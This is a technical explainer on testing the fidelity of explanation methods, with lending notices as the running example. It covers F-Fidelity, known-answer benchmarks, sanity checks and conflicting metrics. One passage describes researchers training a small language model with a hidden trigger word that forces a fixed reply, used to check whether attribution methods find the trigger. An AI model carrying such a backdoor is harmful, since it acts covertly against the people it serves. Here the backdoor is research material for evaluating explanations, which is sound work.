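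F-Fidelity's main weakness is that it tests a fine-tuned copy of the model, not the original. Fine-tuning restored the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy to 73.0 percent with a tenth of the pixels missing, and the copy was almost as accurate as the original on intact images (73.1 against 73.2 percent). But two equally accurate models can make different decisions, or the same decision for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues found that the copy agreed with the original less often the more they masked during fine-tuning, and settled on masking 10 percent as a compromise. In other cases, fine-tuning also changed the accuracy. A Vision Transformer fell from 50.3 to 46.9 percent on intact images, and one of the boiler models rose from 82.2 to 86.4 percent. Heat maps for the original and the copy looked similar, but they were compared only by eye and on a few images. A lender using the method would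 need to show that its copy treats refused applicants as the real model does, and the experiments covered images, sensor readings and text, not loan files.

F-Fidelity may also help decide how many features an explanation should name. Zheng and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the fall in accuracy grows until the explanation includes all the most influential features, and shrinks once the explanation also includes many weaker ones. They confirmed the pattern on images of handwritten digits, where the digit filled between 10 and 25 percent of the image. The proof assumes that the explanation ranks the features correctly, so the method can suggest where to cut off a good explanation but can't show that it is good.

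The noise experiments have a similar limit. They assume that the original explanation was good and that random noise made it worse. A test that passes can distinguish a clean explanation from a scrambled version of it, which is fairly easy. A lender should worry about a tidy list of reasons in which "high debt relative to income" has replaced "age of automobile", and none of these experiments included that kind of error.

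## Tests on models whose correct explanation is known

A tester has to know the true reason for a decision to find out whether a test would catch a false one, such as a notice that gives "high debt relative to income" when the true reason was the age of the car. No one can look up the true reason in a lender's real model, and perturbation tests provide only indirect evidence of it. A known-answer model is built so that the correct explanation of its outputs is known in advance. The tester runs an explanation method on it and compares the result with the known explanation.

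### Data generated by a fixed rule

The most common approach is to invent a rule, use it to label made-up cases and train an ordinary model on them. One benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses cases with twenty features. A weighted sum of the first five, plus slight noise, determines the class, and the other fifteen are irrelevant. The correct attribution for each of the five is its weight times its distance from the average, ignoring the sign, as a share of the total for all five.

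Suppose a rule for default risk uses only missed payments, with a weight of 2, and card balances, with a weight of 1. If an applicant is 1 unit above average on missed payments and 4 units above average on balances, the contributions are 2 and 4, so the correct shares are one third and two thirds. An explanation that puts missed payments first is wrong for this applicant, even though missed payments have the larger weight. Several earlier benchmarks for tabular data fixed a single importance for each feature across the whole dataset, a practice that *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) criticises. Those fixed values can't be used to check a notice about one person.

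Researchers who generate synthetic data choose how the features vary together, so they can also calculate some quantities exactly. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) computed exact Shapley values this way and compared them with the approximations from SHAP and other software.

### Models built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built most of their tabular tests by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them. This gives each network one chosen behaviour, much as a software unit test checks one function. They derived most of the correct attributions by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, and recording how the output changed.

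In one network, some features cancel the effect of others. Lee and colleagues compare it to a medical model that lowers a patient's estimated risk of death when the temperature is normal, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. If a normal temperature lowers the risk score by 4 points and the drug cancels that reduction, a patient with both has the same score as a patient with neither. Removing the drug lowers the score by 4, so the drug's correct attribution is +4. Removing the temperature reading next raises the score by 4, so its correct attribution is −4. Gradient-based methods give both features zero, because a small change in temperature has no effect while the drug is present. Exact SHAP values are +2 for the drug and −2 for the temperature, because SHAP averages over both orders of removal and each feature changes the score in only one of them.

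The correct attributions depend on the order of removal. If Lee and colleagues had removed the temperature first, both would have been zero and the gradient methods would have passed. They used the opposite order for another network, in which one feature changes the weight of another. Their example is a credit score in which the weight of salary depends on whether the client is old or young. If the weight is 5 for old clients and 2 for young ones, an old client with a salary of 3 scores 15. Removing the salary takes away all 15 points, so the benchmark sets the correct attribution for age to zero, even though the same client would have scored only 6 if young. SHAP would give salary 10.5 points and age 4.5, which seems at least as reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

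### Which methods passed

Lee and colleagues ran seven versions of common explanation methods on these networks, with 1,000 test cases and five trials for each. Input × Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from the reference input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the real input with its activity on the reference input. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate SHAP values, the first by fitting a weighted linear formula and the second by averaging over random orders of the features. The team tested LIME with an ordinary linear formula and with lasso, a variant that drops weak features.

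The table gives the mean squared error on the hand-built networks, so zero is a perfect result. In the "meaningful zero" test, a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would. AND and OR are logical rules. The last column gives the average squared attribution to features that cannot affect the result.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND | OR | Irrelevant features |
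|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 62.915 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.000 |
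| LIME, linear | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.000 |

Integrated Gradients passed six of the seven tests, failing only the one with cancelling features, which no method passed. Input × Gradient failed badly on the test with a meaningful zero input because any gradient multiplied by zero is zero. Shapley sampling had the smallest error on cancelling features, and some of its error there and in the interaction column comes from the choice of removal order.

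That choice can't explain why KernelSHAP did so much worse than Shapley sampling, since both estimate the same values. Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of KernelSHAP and LIME to their linear formulas, which are poorly suited to strongly non-linear models. KernelSHAP should approach the exact values if it samples enough combinations of features, so it probably also sampled too few. A lender whose vendor "uses SHAP" should ask which version the vendor uses and how many samples it takes. The gradient methods at the top of the table are of little use for credit models made of decision trees.

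DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 came from its implementation in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. Captum applied a normalisation step to the model's final probabilities, but DeepLIFT's designers had recommended applying it to the scores from which the model calculates them. When Lee and colleagues applied the step to those scores, the error fell to zero. A perturbation test on an ordinary model might also have shown a poor score, but it would have been much harder to tell whether the method, the model or the code was at fault.

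Researchers have also built image classifiers by hand. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented in August 2026, used such classifiers to test several widely used explanation methods and found four kinds of error. The methods were not equally accurate for pixels that raised the score and pixels that lowered it. They highlighted every instance of an object when only some of them counted, and they explained non-linear relationships incorrectly. They also failed to show when the model had chosen a class because something was absent. This last error would matter in lending, where reasons such as "insufficient bank references" are common.

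### Planting a cue

A tester who wants to use an ordinary trained model can plant a cue in its training data. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen image benchmarks with known answers. For one of them, Zhou and colleagues altered photographs with watermarks, blurring or other changes that any sufficiently accurate classifier had to rely on. The score is the percentage of the attribution that falls on the altered region.

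A lender could do the same with a copy of its loan files. The tester replaces each outcome with a coin toss, then sets the branch code to 7 for every "default" and to 3 for every "repaid". The other features now contain no information about the outcome, so a model that ignored the branch code would be right about half the time on new cases. If the trained model is right 98 percent of the time, it must be using the branch code, and the correct explanation is that feature alone. An attribution that assigns the branch code only 60 percent of the total has wrongly assigned nearly all of the remaining 40 percent to other features.

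Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle" and to answer normally otherwise. They made two versions, and both gave that reply every time the word appeared. The more aggressively trained version lost much of its general ability, solving 8 percent of a set of school maths problems, while the original model solved about half.

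On this second version, the method of removing one word at a time and recording the effect put all the attribution on the trigger word. Shapley sampling put 67 percent there, LIME 37, KernelSHAP 14 and Integrated Gradients 4. On the more normal version, no method put even 8 percent on the trigger word. The methods may have failed, or the milder training may have left the response dependent on other parts of the prompt as well. Knowing that a cue is necessary doesn't establish how much attribution it should get.

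### Testing the fidelity metrics themselves

A known correct explanation can also be used to test fidelity metrics, because a good metric should give a perfect explanation a perfect score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried this with decision trees, which a person can read directly. They trained trees to calculate a number from the circles, squares and crosses in an image. For each image, they followed the tree's path to its answer and marked the pixels it checked. They weighted these pixels using impurity, a measure of how mixed the training cases are at each branch.

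They scored these explanations with four metrics on 2,000 images with plain black backgrounds, then repeated the test with a second tree on 2,000 images with textured backgrounds. Two of the metrics, faithfulness correlation and infidelity, are described earlier. The other two are the faithfulness estimate, which is similar to faithfulness correlation but changes one region at a time, and region perturbation, which resembles a deletion curve.

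| Metric | Perfect score, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

According to the abstract, even the best metric was about 30 percent away from the value it should have given. The averages in the results differ somewhat, with the best 21 percent short on black backgrounds and 51 percent short on textured ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics were too unreliable for real use. They blamed the textured results on unfamiliar inputs, since blacking out pixels changes a textured image much more than one with a black background.

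However, the explanations were perfect only in a limited sense. They correctly list the pixels that the tree checked, but their weights are based on impurity, which describes the training data, while the metrics compare those weights with changes in one output. For example, a tree might check income first and debts second, and give anyone with high debts a 30 percent risk whatever their income. For an applicant with high debts, income would get a weight because it is on the path, but changing it would not affect the estimate. A metric that gave this explanation a low score would be working properly. Differences in scale may also explain part of the very large infidelity figure. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but it probably overstates how inaccurate the metrics are.

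Later work has mostly supported the conclusion. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, and the 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cites it among several evaluations that found widely used metrics unreliable and unstable across settings. Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity test addresses the same problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, argues that current metrics measure different notions of faithfulness. It recommends working out what each one measures and where it fails instead of looking for one universal score.

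### Scrambling the model

A tester can sometimes show that an explanation is wrong without knowing the correct one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and generating the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned. For a model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so it does change when the weights change.

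"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods by scrambling image classifiers, both one layer at a time and cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. A second check compared the explanations of a properly trained model with those of a model trained to memorise shuffled labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, because their explanations changed with the model. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, barely changed however much of the network was scrambled. Its heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using any model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird in one photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once.

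Later researchers accepted the basic idea but questioned the results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Its earlier failure may therefore have been due more to the task than to the method. When an image contains a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object.

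Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. First, the check gives better scores to explanations that change a lot, which favours random noise. They proved that noise unrelated to the image gets close to the best possible score on a similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues had used. Second, scrambling only the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the scrambled model won't either, and a faithful explanation should show this both before and after scrambling. In some networks, connections that skip layers carry so much of the signal that scrambling one layer hardly changes the output. In their occlusion tests, which covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, the reverse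 of the ranking from the randomisation check.

The check is therefore useful for finding explanations that ignore the model, but not for ranking the methods that pass, since even reasons picked at random would pass. A credit model made of decision trees has no layers of weights to scramble, but a lender can still shuffle the outcomes in its training data and retrain. If refused applicants still get the same four reasons from the retrained model, which has learned nothing about default, the reasons aren't coming from the model.

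### From a built model to a deployed one

A trained model may not use the rule that generated its data. Suppose the rule gives income a weight of 4 and ignores bank deposits, but the two are always equal in the data. A model that gives each a weight of 2 makes the same predictions as the rule. An explanation that credits the two equally is correct for this model, but a benchmark that checks explanations against the rule would count it as wrong because the rule uses only income.

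To guard against this, *AGOP-IxG* scores only the cases that the model classified correctly, about 921 out of 1,000 for its linear rule. This removes cases where the model clearly departed from the rule, but it would remove none in the income example. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on busy backgrounds and treats an accuracy of about 99 percent as evidence that its models rely on the shapes. That is reasonable if the backgrounds reveal nothing about the class, but accuracy alone is poor evidence. When Lee and colleagues made certain backgrounds more common with certain shapes, one type of network apparently learned to use the backgrounds. Its average accuracy rose from 86 to 93 percent, while the share of attribution on the shapes fell from about 95 percent to about half.

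A better approach is to measure what the trained model does. In 2023, Hesse and colleagues removed a beak or a wing from computer-generated birds and recorded the change in the model's output. Their training images included birds with missing parts, so the model had already seen images like the altered ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the idea to tabular data in their 2026 framework. They divided each feature's range into 100 steps, lowered one feature by a single step and took the change in output as its correct importance. Plain gradients scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to these correct values, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME. But gradients were bound to score highest because they also measure the effect of small changes, while KernelSHAP and LIME measured the effect of setting a feature to zero.

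Using a hand-built model avoids the risk that the model never learned the intended rule, but a method that explains it well may not do so for a deployed model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of their networks have only ten features and a single behaviour. Results also vary with the type of data. In the 2026 framework, KernelSHAP's similarity score was 0.60 on tables but only 0.007 on time series, where it treated every moment as a separate feature. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on synthetic data and found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. Exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features. A credit model with forty correlated features is much harder to explain than any model in XAI-Units.

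A method's failure on a small model is better evidence of how it will perform on a large one than a pass is. If a method can't handle two features that cancel each other in a tiny network, there is little reason to trust it on a large model that may contain many such pairs. A pass is more informative if the lender runs the test on its real applicants' files, with the same forty features and their real correlations. The lender can replace its credit model with a formula it has written, including some interactions between features, and leave the rest of the software that produces the notices unchanged. For some refused applicants, the formula could make the age of the car the main reason, and the lender could then check whether their notices mention it.

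## Choosing a test when the tests disagree

A lender that wants to test explanations of its real model has many perturbation tests to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), the review behind the DFKI catalogue of metrics, covers 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. Some groups measure qualities other than fidelity, such as how short or how stable an explanation is. One of these qualities, "coverage", describes the explanation itself, not the share of cases that received one. The review also lists 30 earlier reviews, 14 of which collected metrics more or less systematically. The field still has no agreed metrics or procedure for evaluation.

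### How far the tests agree

Researchers have known for some time that explanations disagree with each other and that tests of explanations do too. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and according to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychometrics to the metrics for saliency maps. The metrics didn't all measure the same notion of fidelity, according to Shanklin and colleagues' summary of the study.

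Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, scores 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D scans and point clouds (objects represented as points in space). Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure simplicity. To see whether metrics for the same quality gave a method similar ranks, they tested statistically whether its ranks varied less than random ones would.

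On images, the metrics agreed about three methods, including KernelSHAP, in a large majority of cases. They agreed about four others, including occlusion and Input × Gradient, in only about 27 percent of cases, which is not much better than the roughly 10 percent expected from random ranks. However, each test used only three to eleven ranks, so it could easily miss moderate agreement.

The next table gives some of the ranks for images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). DeepLIFT SHAP uses DeepLIFT to estimate SHAP values, and LRP Attention is a method for transformer networks.

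| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Region perturbation | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| LRP Attention | 16 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| LIME | 14 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 17 |

Occlusion came third on region perturbation and fifteenth on deletion, although both tests remove the most important parts of the image first. KernelSHAP, however, ranked close to the bottom on nearly every metric. DeepLIFT SHAP did far better even though both methods estimate SHAP values, which is another reason for a lender to ask a vendor which version of SHAP it uses.

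Rankings also depended on the type of data. On the insertion test, LIME came last of 17 methods for images and first of 14 for point clouds. Klein and colleagues think that LIME and KernelSHAP perform poorly when there are very many inputs. A loan file has far fewer inputs than an image, so LIME's poor results on images are weak evidence about how it would do in lending.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used data closer to a lender's. They trained three kinds of model on 32 tabular datasets and explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which they call feature ablation. They scored the explanations with the faithfulness estimate, where 1 is best, and with selectivity, a version of the deletion curve where lower is better.

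Pereira and colleagues grouped the results into ten bands by the accuracy of the models. On cases that all three models got right, the average faithfulness estimate in each band was 0.81 to 0.94 for occlusion, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. On selectivity, the three methods differed by at most about 0.04 in any band. A lender would conclude from the faithfulness estimate that occlusion is by far the best method, but from selectivity that the choice hardly matters.

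Pereira and colleagues suggest that occlusion scored so well because the faithfulness estimate works nearly the same way. The estimate therefore largely compares occlusion with itself. They consider selectivity a fairer way to compare occlusion with the other two methods.

Two other papers measured how closely the rankings from different tests match. *DocXEval* (2026) tested explanations of models that read documents as both text and images. Some metrics were moderately correlated, at around 0.5 to 0.65, but infidelity was one of two that did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposed a test that builds a predictor from the explanations and checks how well the predictor works on new cases. It compared this test's rankings of four explanation methods with those from older tests, in 1,040 combinations of dataset,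 model and data split. The new test's rankings had an average correlation of 0.45 with those from the faithfulness correlation test and 0.43 with those from infidelity, so they were related but often different.

Results on medical images are similar. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on ordinary photographs and ten medical datasets, using three image models and six metrics. With a ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had the best average rank for eye scans, Guided Backpropagation for skin images and plain gradients for ultrasound. GradCAM ranked first overall on one transformer model and occlusion on another, although the two models had the same basic design and differed mainly in their training.

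The full score tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* contain an even clearer reversal. On photographs, GradCAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods on the ResNet-50 and the worst deletion score. On microscope images of tissue, it had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score. The insertion scores for the tissue images ranged only from 0.326 to 0.378, so a small difference could move a method from first place to last.

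Such narrow margins may help explain the more reassuring conclusion of Klein and colleagues that, within the same type of data, rankings usually carried over from one dataset or model to another, with exceptions including GradCAM. They also combined scores across datasets and models before ranking the methods, which smooths out small differences.

### What a benchmark ranking can and cannot tell a lender

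Software makes these tests easy to run. Quantus, an open-source toolkit, has 27 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness, according to the comparison by Pereira and colleagues. It accepts any explanation that consists of a number for each feature. Captum, the library that Pereira and colleagues used to generate their explanations, has one faithfulness metric.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) criticises the OpenXAI suite, the source of the PGI and PGU measures, for relying on synthetic data, and describes the Quantus suite as built for image classifiers. Pereira and colleagues ran into this limit of Quantus when they used selectivity. Quantus treats selectivity as an image metric, so they had to reformat each row of data as an image, with each feature as a pixel.

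A ranking is most useful for ruling methods out. If a method does badly on nearly every test, with data and models like the lender's, the lender has good reason to drop it or to check its setup, including the number of samples. The lender can also use a ranking to choose a shortlist of methods to test on its own model.

The top method in a ranking may still be unfaithful, since a ranking only compares methods with one another. Klein and colleagues say that LATEC doesn't measure how faithful any single method is. Scoring explanations that contain no information can give a rough baseline. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) scored three dummy methods, such as random saliency maps, alongside nine real ones in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. If a random list of reasons scores about as well as the vendor's, either the vendor's explanations are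 poor or the test can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

A low fidelity score can be caused by the model rather than the explanation method. If a model's features interact strongly, no list of separate amounts for each feature can describe it well. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* also reports how close the model is to a simple sum of separate effects. A low fidelity score points to a poor explanation when the model is nearly a simple sum, but it may be the best that any feature attribution could achieve when the model has many interactions.

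Average ranks need care because they often combine different qualities. Kowsar and colleagues average six metrics, including one for stability. An explanation that never changed would get a perfect stability score whatever the model did. Their score tables also give identical values for two of the six metrics, so the average counts the same result twice. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, LIME was generally the most stable of the three methods under small changes but had the lowest faithfulness estimates. A lender that chose a method by average rank could therefore get stable but wrong explanations.

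### The three parts of a fidelity test

Shanklin and colleagues propose an explanation for why the tests disagree and a way to choose between them. They divide a fidelity test into three parts: the comparisons it makes, the rule that judges each comparison, and the way it combines the judgements. A test of comprehensiveness, for example, compares the applicant's file with a copy that lacks the named features. The rule is that a larger fall in the score is better, and with only one comparison there is nothing to combine.

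They rewrote eight existing tests in this form, which makes their differences easier to see. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation differ in how they evaluate the comparisons and combine the evaluations. PGI and PGU differ in which features they alter and which results they score highly. The account covers tests of feature attributions and rationales, but only those that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model.

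Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a case in which three tests each prefer a different explanation of the same output. The model has four features and a score of 20. Removing only the first feature lowers the score by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The three explanations assign these amounts to the features, and each rationale consists of the two features with the largest amounts:

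| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation matches the four single removals exactly, so it has an infidelity of zero. But if the tester keeps only its top two features, the score drops from 20 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't unusual.

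Tests may disagree in this way because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or because they agree on what to measure but use tests with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement, and that each test completes it differently. All eight tests share a basic standard, since they evaluate an explanation by the model's outputs. But each defines a different quantity, so they would still disagree even if each measured its own quantity perfectly.

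Their other argument is that a list of reasons is often not definite enough to check for accuracy. If a notice lists "high card balances" and "missed payments", the applicant could take it to mean that the lender would have approved the loan without these problems, or that these problems would have been enough for a refusal whatever else was in the file. Either reading could be true while the other is false, and the applicant can't tell from the list which one the lender means. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right reading has to depend on what the explanation is used for.

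If the tests measure different properties, averaging their scores is usually a mistake. For example, if one test measures whether the reasons were necessary and another measures whether they were sufficient, the average measures neither property. Averaging the readings of several thermometers makes sense because they all measure temperature, so their errors partly cancel out.

The account probably doesn't explain every disagreement. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on the deletion test changed with the colour that replaced the deleted pixels. Using black instead of grey doesn't seem to change the claim about the model, so at least part of that disagreement looks like measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, saying that the choice of reference value may be part of the claim in some settings and part of the measurement in others.

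### Three families of test

Shanklin and colleagues sort the eight tests into three families, each based on a different interpretation of the explanation. The table adds an example of who might rely on each interpretation.

| Family | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Tests | Possible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attributions predict or follow the changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | A model reviewer who reads that card balances added 12 points to the risk |
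| Dependence | The score moves when the named features change | Comprehensiveness, deletion curves, PGI | An applicant who wants to know which problems to fix |
| Retained support or invariance | The score holds when only the named features stay, or when the others change | Sufficiency, insertion curves, PGU | A developer who wants to confirm that the other features hardly matter |

Tests of dependence and tests of retained support give opposite results for some simple rules. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 to the risk score if an applicant has either a short credit history or high utilisation, which means using most of the available credit. An applicant with both still gets only 4. Lowering only this applicant's utilisation leaves the score the same, so a test of dependence gives utilisation no importance. But high utilisation alone would add the full 4, so a test of retained support gives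 it maximum importance.

Now suppose the model adds the 4 only if the applicant has both problems. Fixing the high utilisation removes the whole penalty, so the test of dependence gives utilisation full importance. High utilisation alone would add nothing, so the test of retained support gives it no importance. Both tests describe the model correctly in both cases. If the tests disagree sharply on a lender's real model, the lender should look for interactions like these before blaming the explanation method.

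### The credit example

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to a procedure for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed the procedure in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors so that, for example, several measures of credit history become one reason. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

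This procedure for choosing reasons also implies a fidelity test. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for notices of a fixed length, it gives the same ranking as a variant of faithfulness correlation. In this variant, the tester switches groups of factors to their reference values and correlates the fall in the score with the fraction of the named reasons in each group. The notice with the highest correlation is always the one the Shapley rule would choose. A lender that adopts the procedure therefore also adopts a definition of a faithful notice, perhaps without realizing it.

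That view depends partly on the reference profile. Nair and colleagues illustrated their procedure with a favourable applicant, at the 75th percentile on each feature, though it allows other profiles. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice is meant to tell applicants where they fell short of approval. Suppose an applicant has made three recent credit inquiries, the same number as a typical applicant who just passed, while the favourable profile has none. A comparison with the favourable profile would count the inquiries against the applicant, even though people with just as many get loans. The CFPB's commentary supports using a profile near the line but doesn't require it, since it also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

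The harder question is how to treat factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency, meaning late payments, adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. (Log-odds are another way of expressing a probability, where 0 means 50 percent and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

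The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally between history and utilisation because both contribute to them in the same way. The shares are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries and 2 each for history and utilisation. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would.

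This difference could decide whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose the applicant's log-odds of default are 2, an 88 percent chance, and the lender refuses anyone above 20 percent. Correcting the utilisation alone would lower the estimate to 12 percent, and the lender would approve the loan. Correcting the delinquency alone would lower it to 27 percent, and correcting the inquiries alone to 38 percent, so the lender would still refuse in either case.

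The main argument for the Shapley rule is that it counts every point once. The four problems together add 9.5 points, and their Shapley shares sum to the same total. The effects of correcting each problem on its own sum to 13.5, because the same 4 points count for both history and utilisation. If "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score, then delinquency and inquiries are the principal reasons. The regulation neither requires nor rules out this meaning.

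The argument against it is that Congress wanted notices not only to discourage discrimination but also to help applicants improve their applications and find errors. Suppose a card company reports too low a credit limit, which makes the applicant's utilisation look high. A notice that names only delinquency and inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check the utilisation figure, even though correcting it would be enough to get the loan.

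But Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rule that names the factors with the largest individual effects fails when either of two problems is enough for a penalty. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so the rule would name neither, however large the penalty. The next table shows that even in the original example, the two factors with the largest individual effects make a rather poor pair. All figures are in log-odds, and higher is better in every column.

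| Reasons named | Total of Shapley shares | Fall if the applicant corrects each one alone | Fall if the applicant corrects both | Penalty if these were the only problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 3 and 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 5 | 4 and 3 | 7 | 3 |

An applicant who fixes both history and utilisation gains no more than one who fixes only one of them. If the applicant is likely to fix everything on the notice, the best pair to list is utilisation and delinquency, which neither of the other rules would choose. History and delinquency would do equally well, but an applicant can usually lower utilisation faster than lengthen a credit history. Delinquency and inquiries do best in the last column because they are the only two problems that add to the risk independently.

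Shanklin and colleagues don't say which test is better. They say that a lender using the Shapley rule should justify using shares of responsibility to decide which factors the notice names, and explain how the result helps applicants find the problems that matter. In this example the lender could name all four factors, since the regulation doesn't limit the notice to two. But with a real model that uses dozens of factors, the lender has to stop somewhere, and interactions can push an important factor below the cut-off.

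### Choosing a test and reporting its rivals

The lender should first write down the claim, the audience and the comparison group, preferably before it runs any tests. For an adverse action notice, the claim might be that correcting any named factor would lower this applicant's estimated risk more than correcting any omitted one. The audience is the refused applicant, and the comparison group might be applicants who narrowly passed.

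The claim determines which test to use. This claim belongs to the dependence family, so the tester changes one factor at a time to values from applicants who narrowly passed, reruns the model and checks whether the named factors produce the largest falls in its output. In the example above, a notice would pass this test if it named history and utilisation, but fail if it named delinquency and inquiries.

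The choice of test would change if the claim did. If the lender decides that a notice should help applicants who fix everything on it, the tester should change all the named factors together. If a model reviewer relies on the sizes of the attributions, the test should check those sizes, as infidelity does. The lender may therefore need one test for its notices and another for its internal reports, even when the same software produces both.

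The lender should fix all the test's settings and reference values in advance. Seth and Sarkarapu warn that people can also tune explanations to score well on a metric without reflecting the model. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions, on the grounds that an attribution means little without the assumptions behind it. For a fidelity test, the lender should record at least the reference values, the number of features changed at once, the number of cases and the result that would count as a failure.

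The report should then give the results of rival tests beside those of the main test, without averaging them. For the notices, the lender could report how often the named reasons pass the single-correction test, how often they are also the best set to correct together, and how often they would be enough for a refusal on their own. It should add the pass rate for random lists of reasons of the same length. Someone who reads the notices differently from the lender can then see how often the named reasons pass the test that fits that reading.

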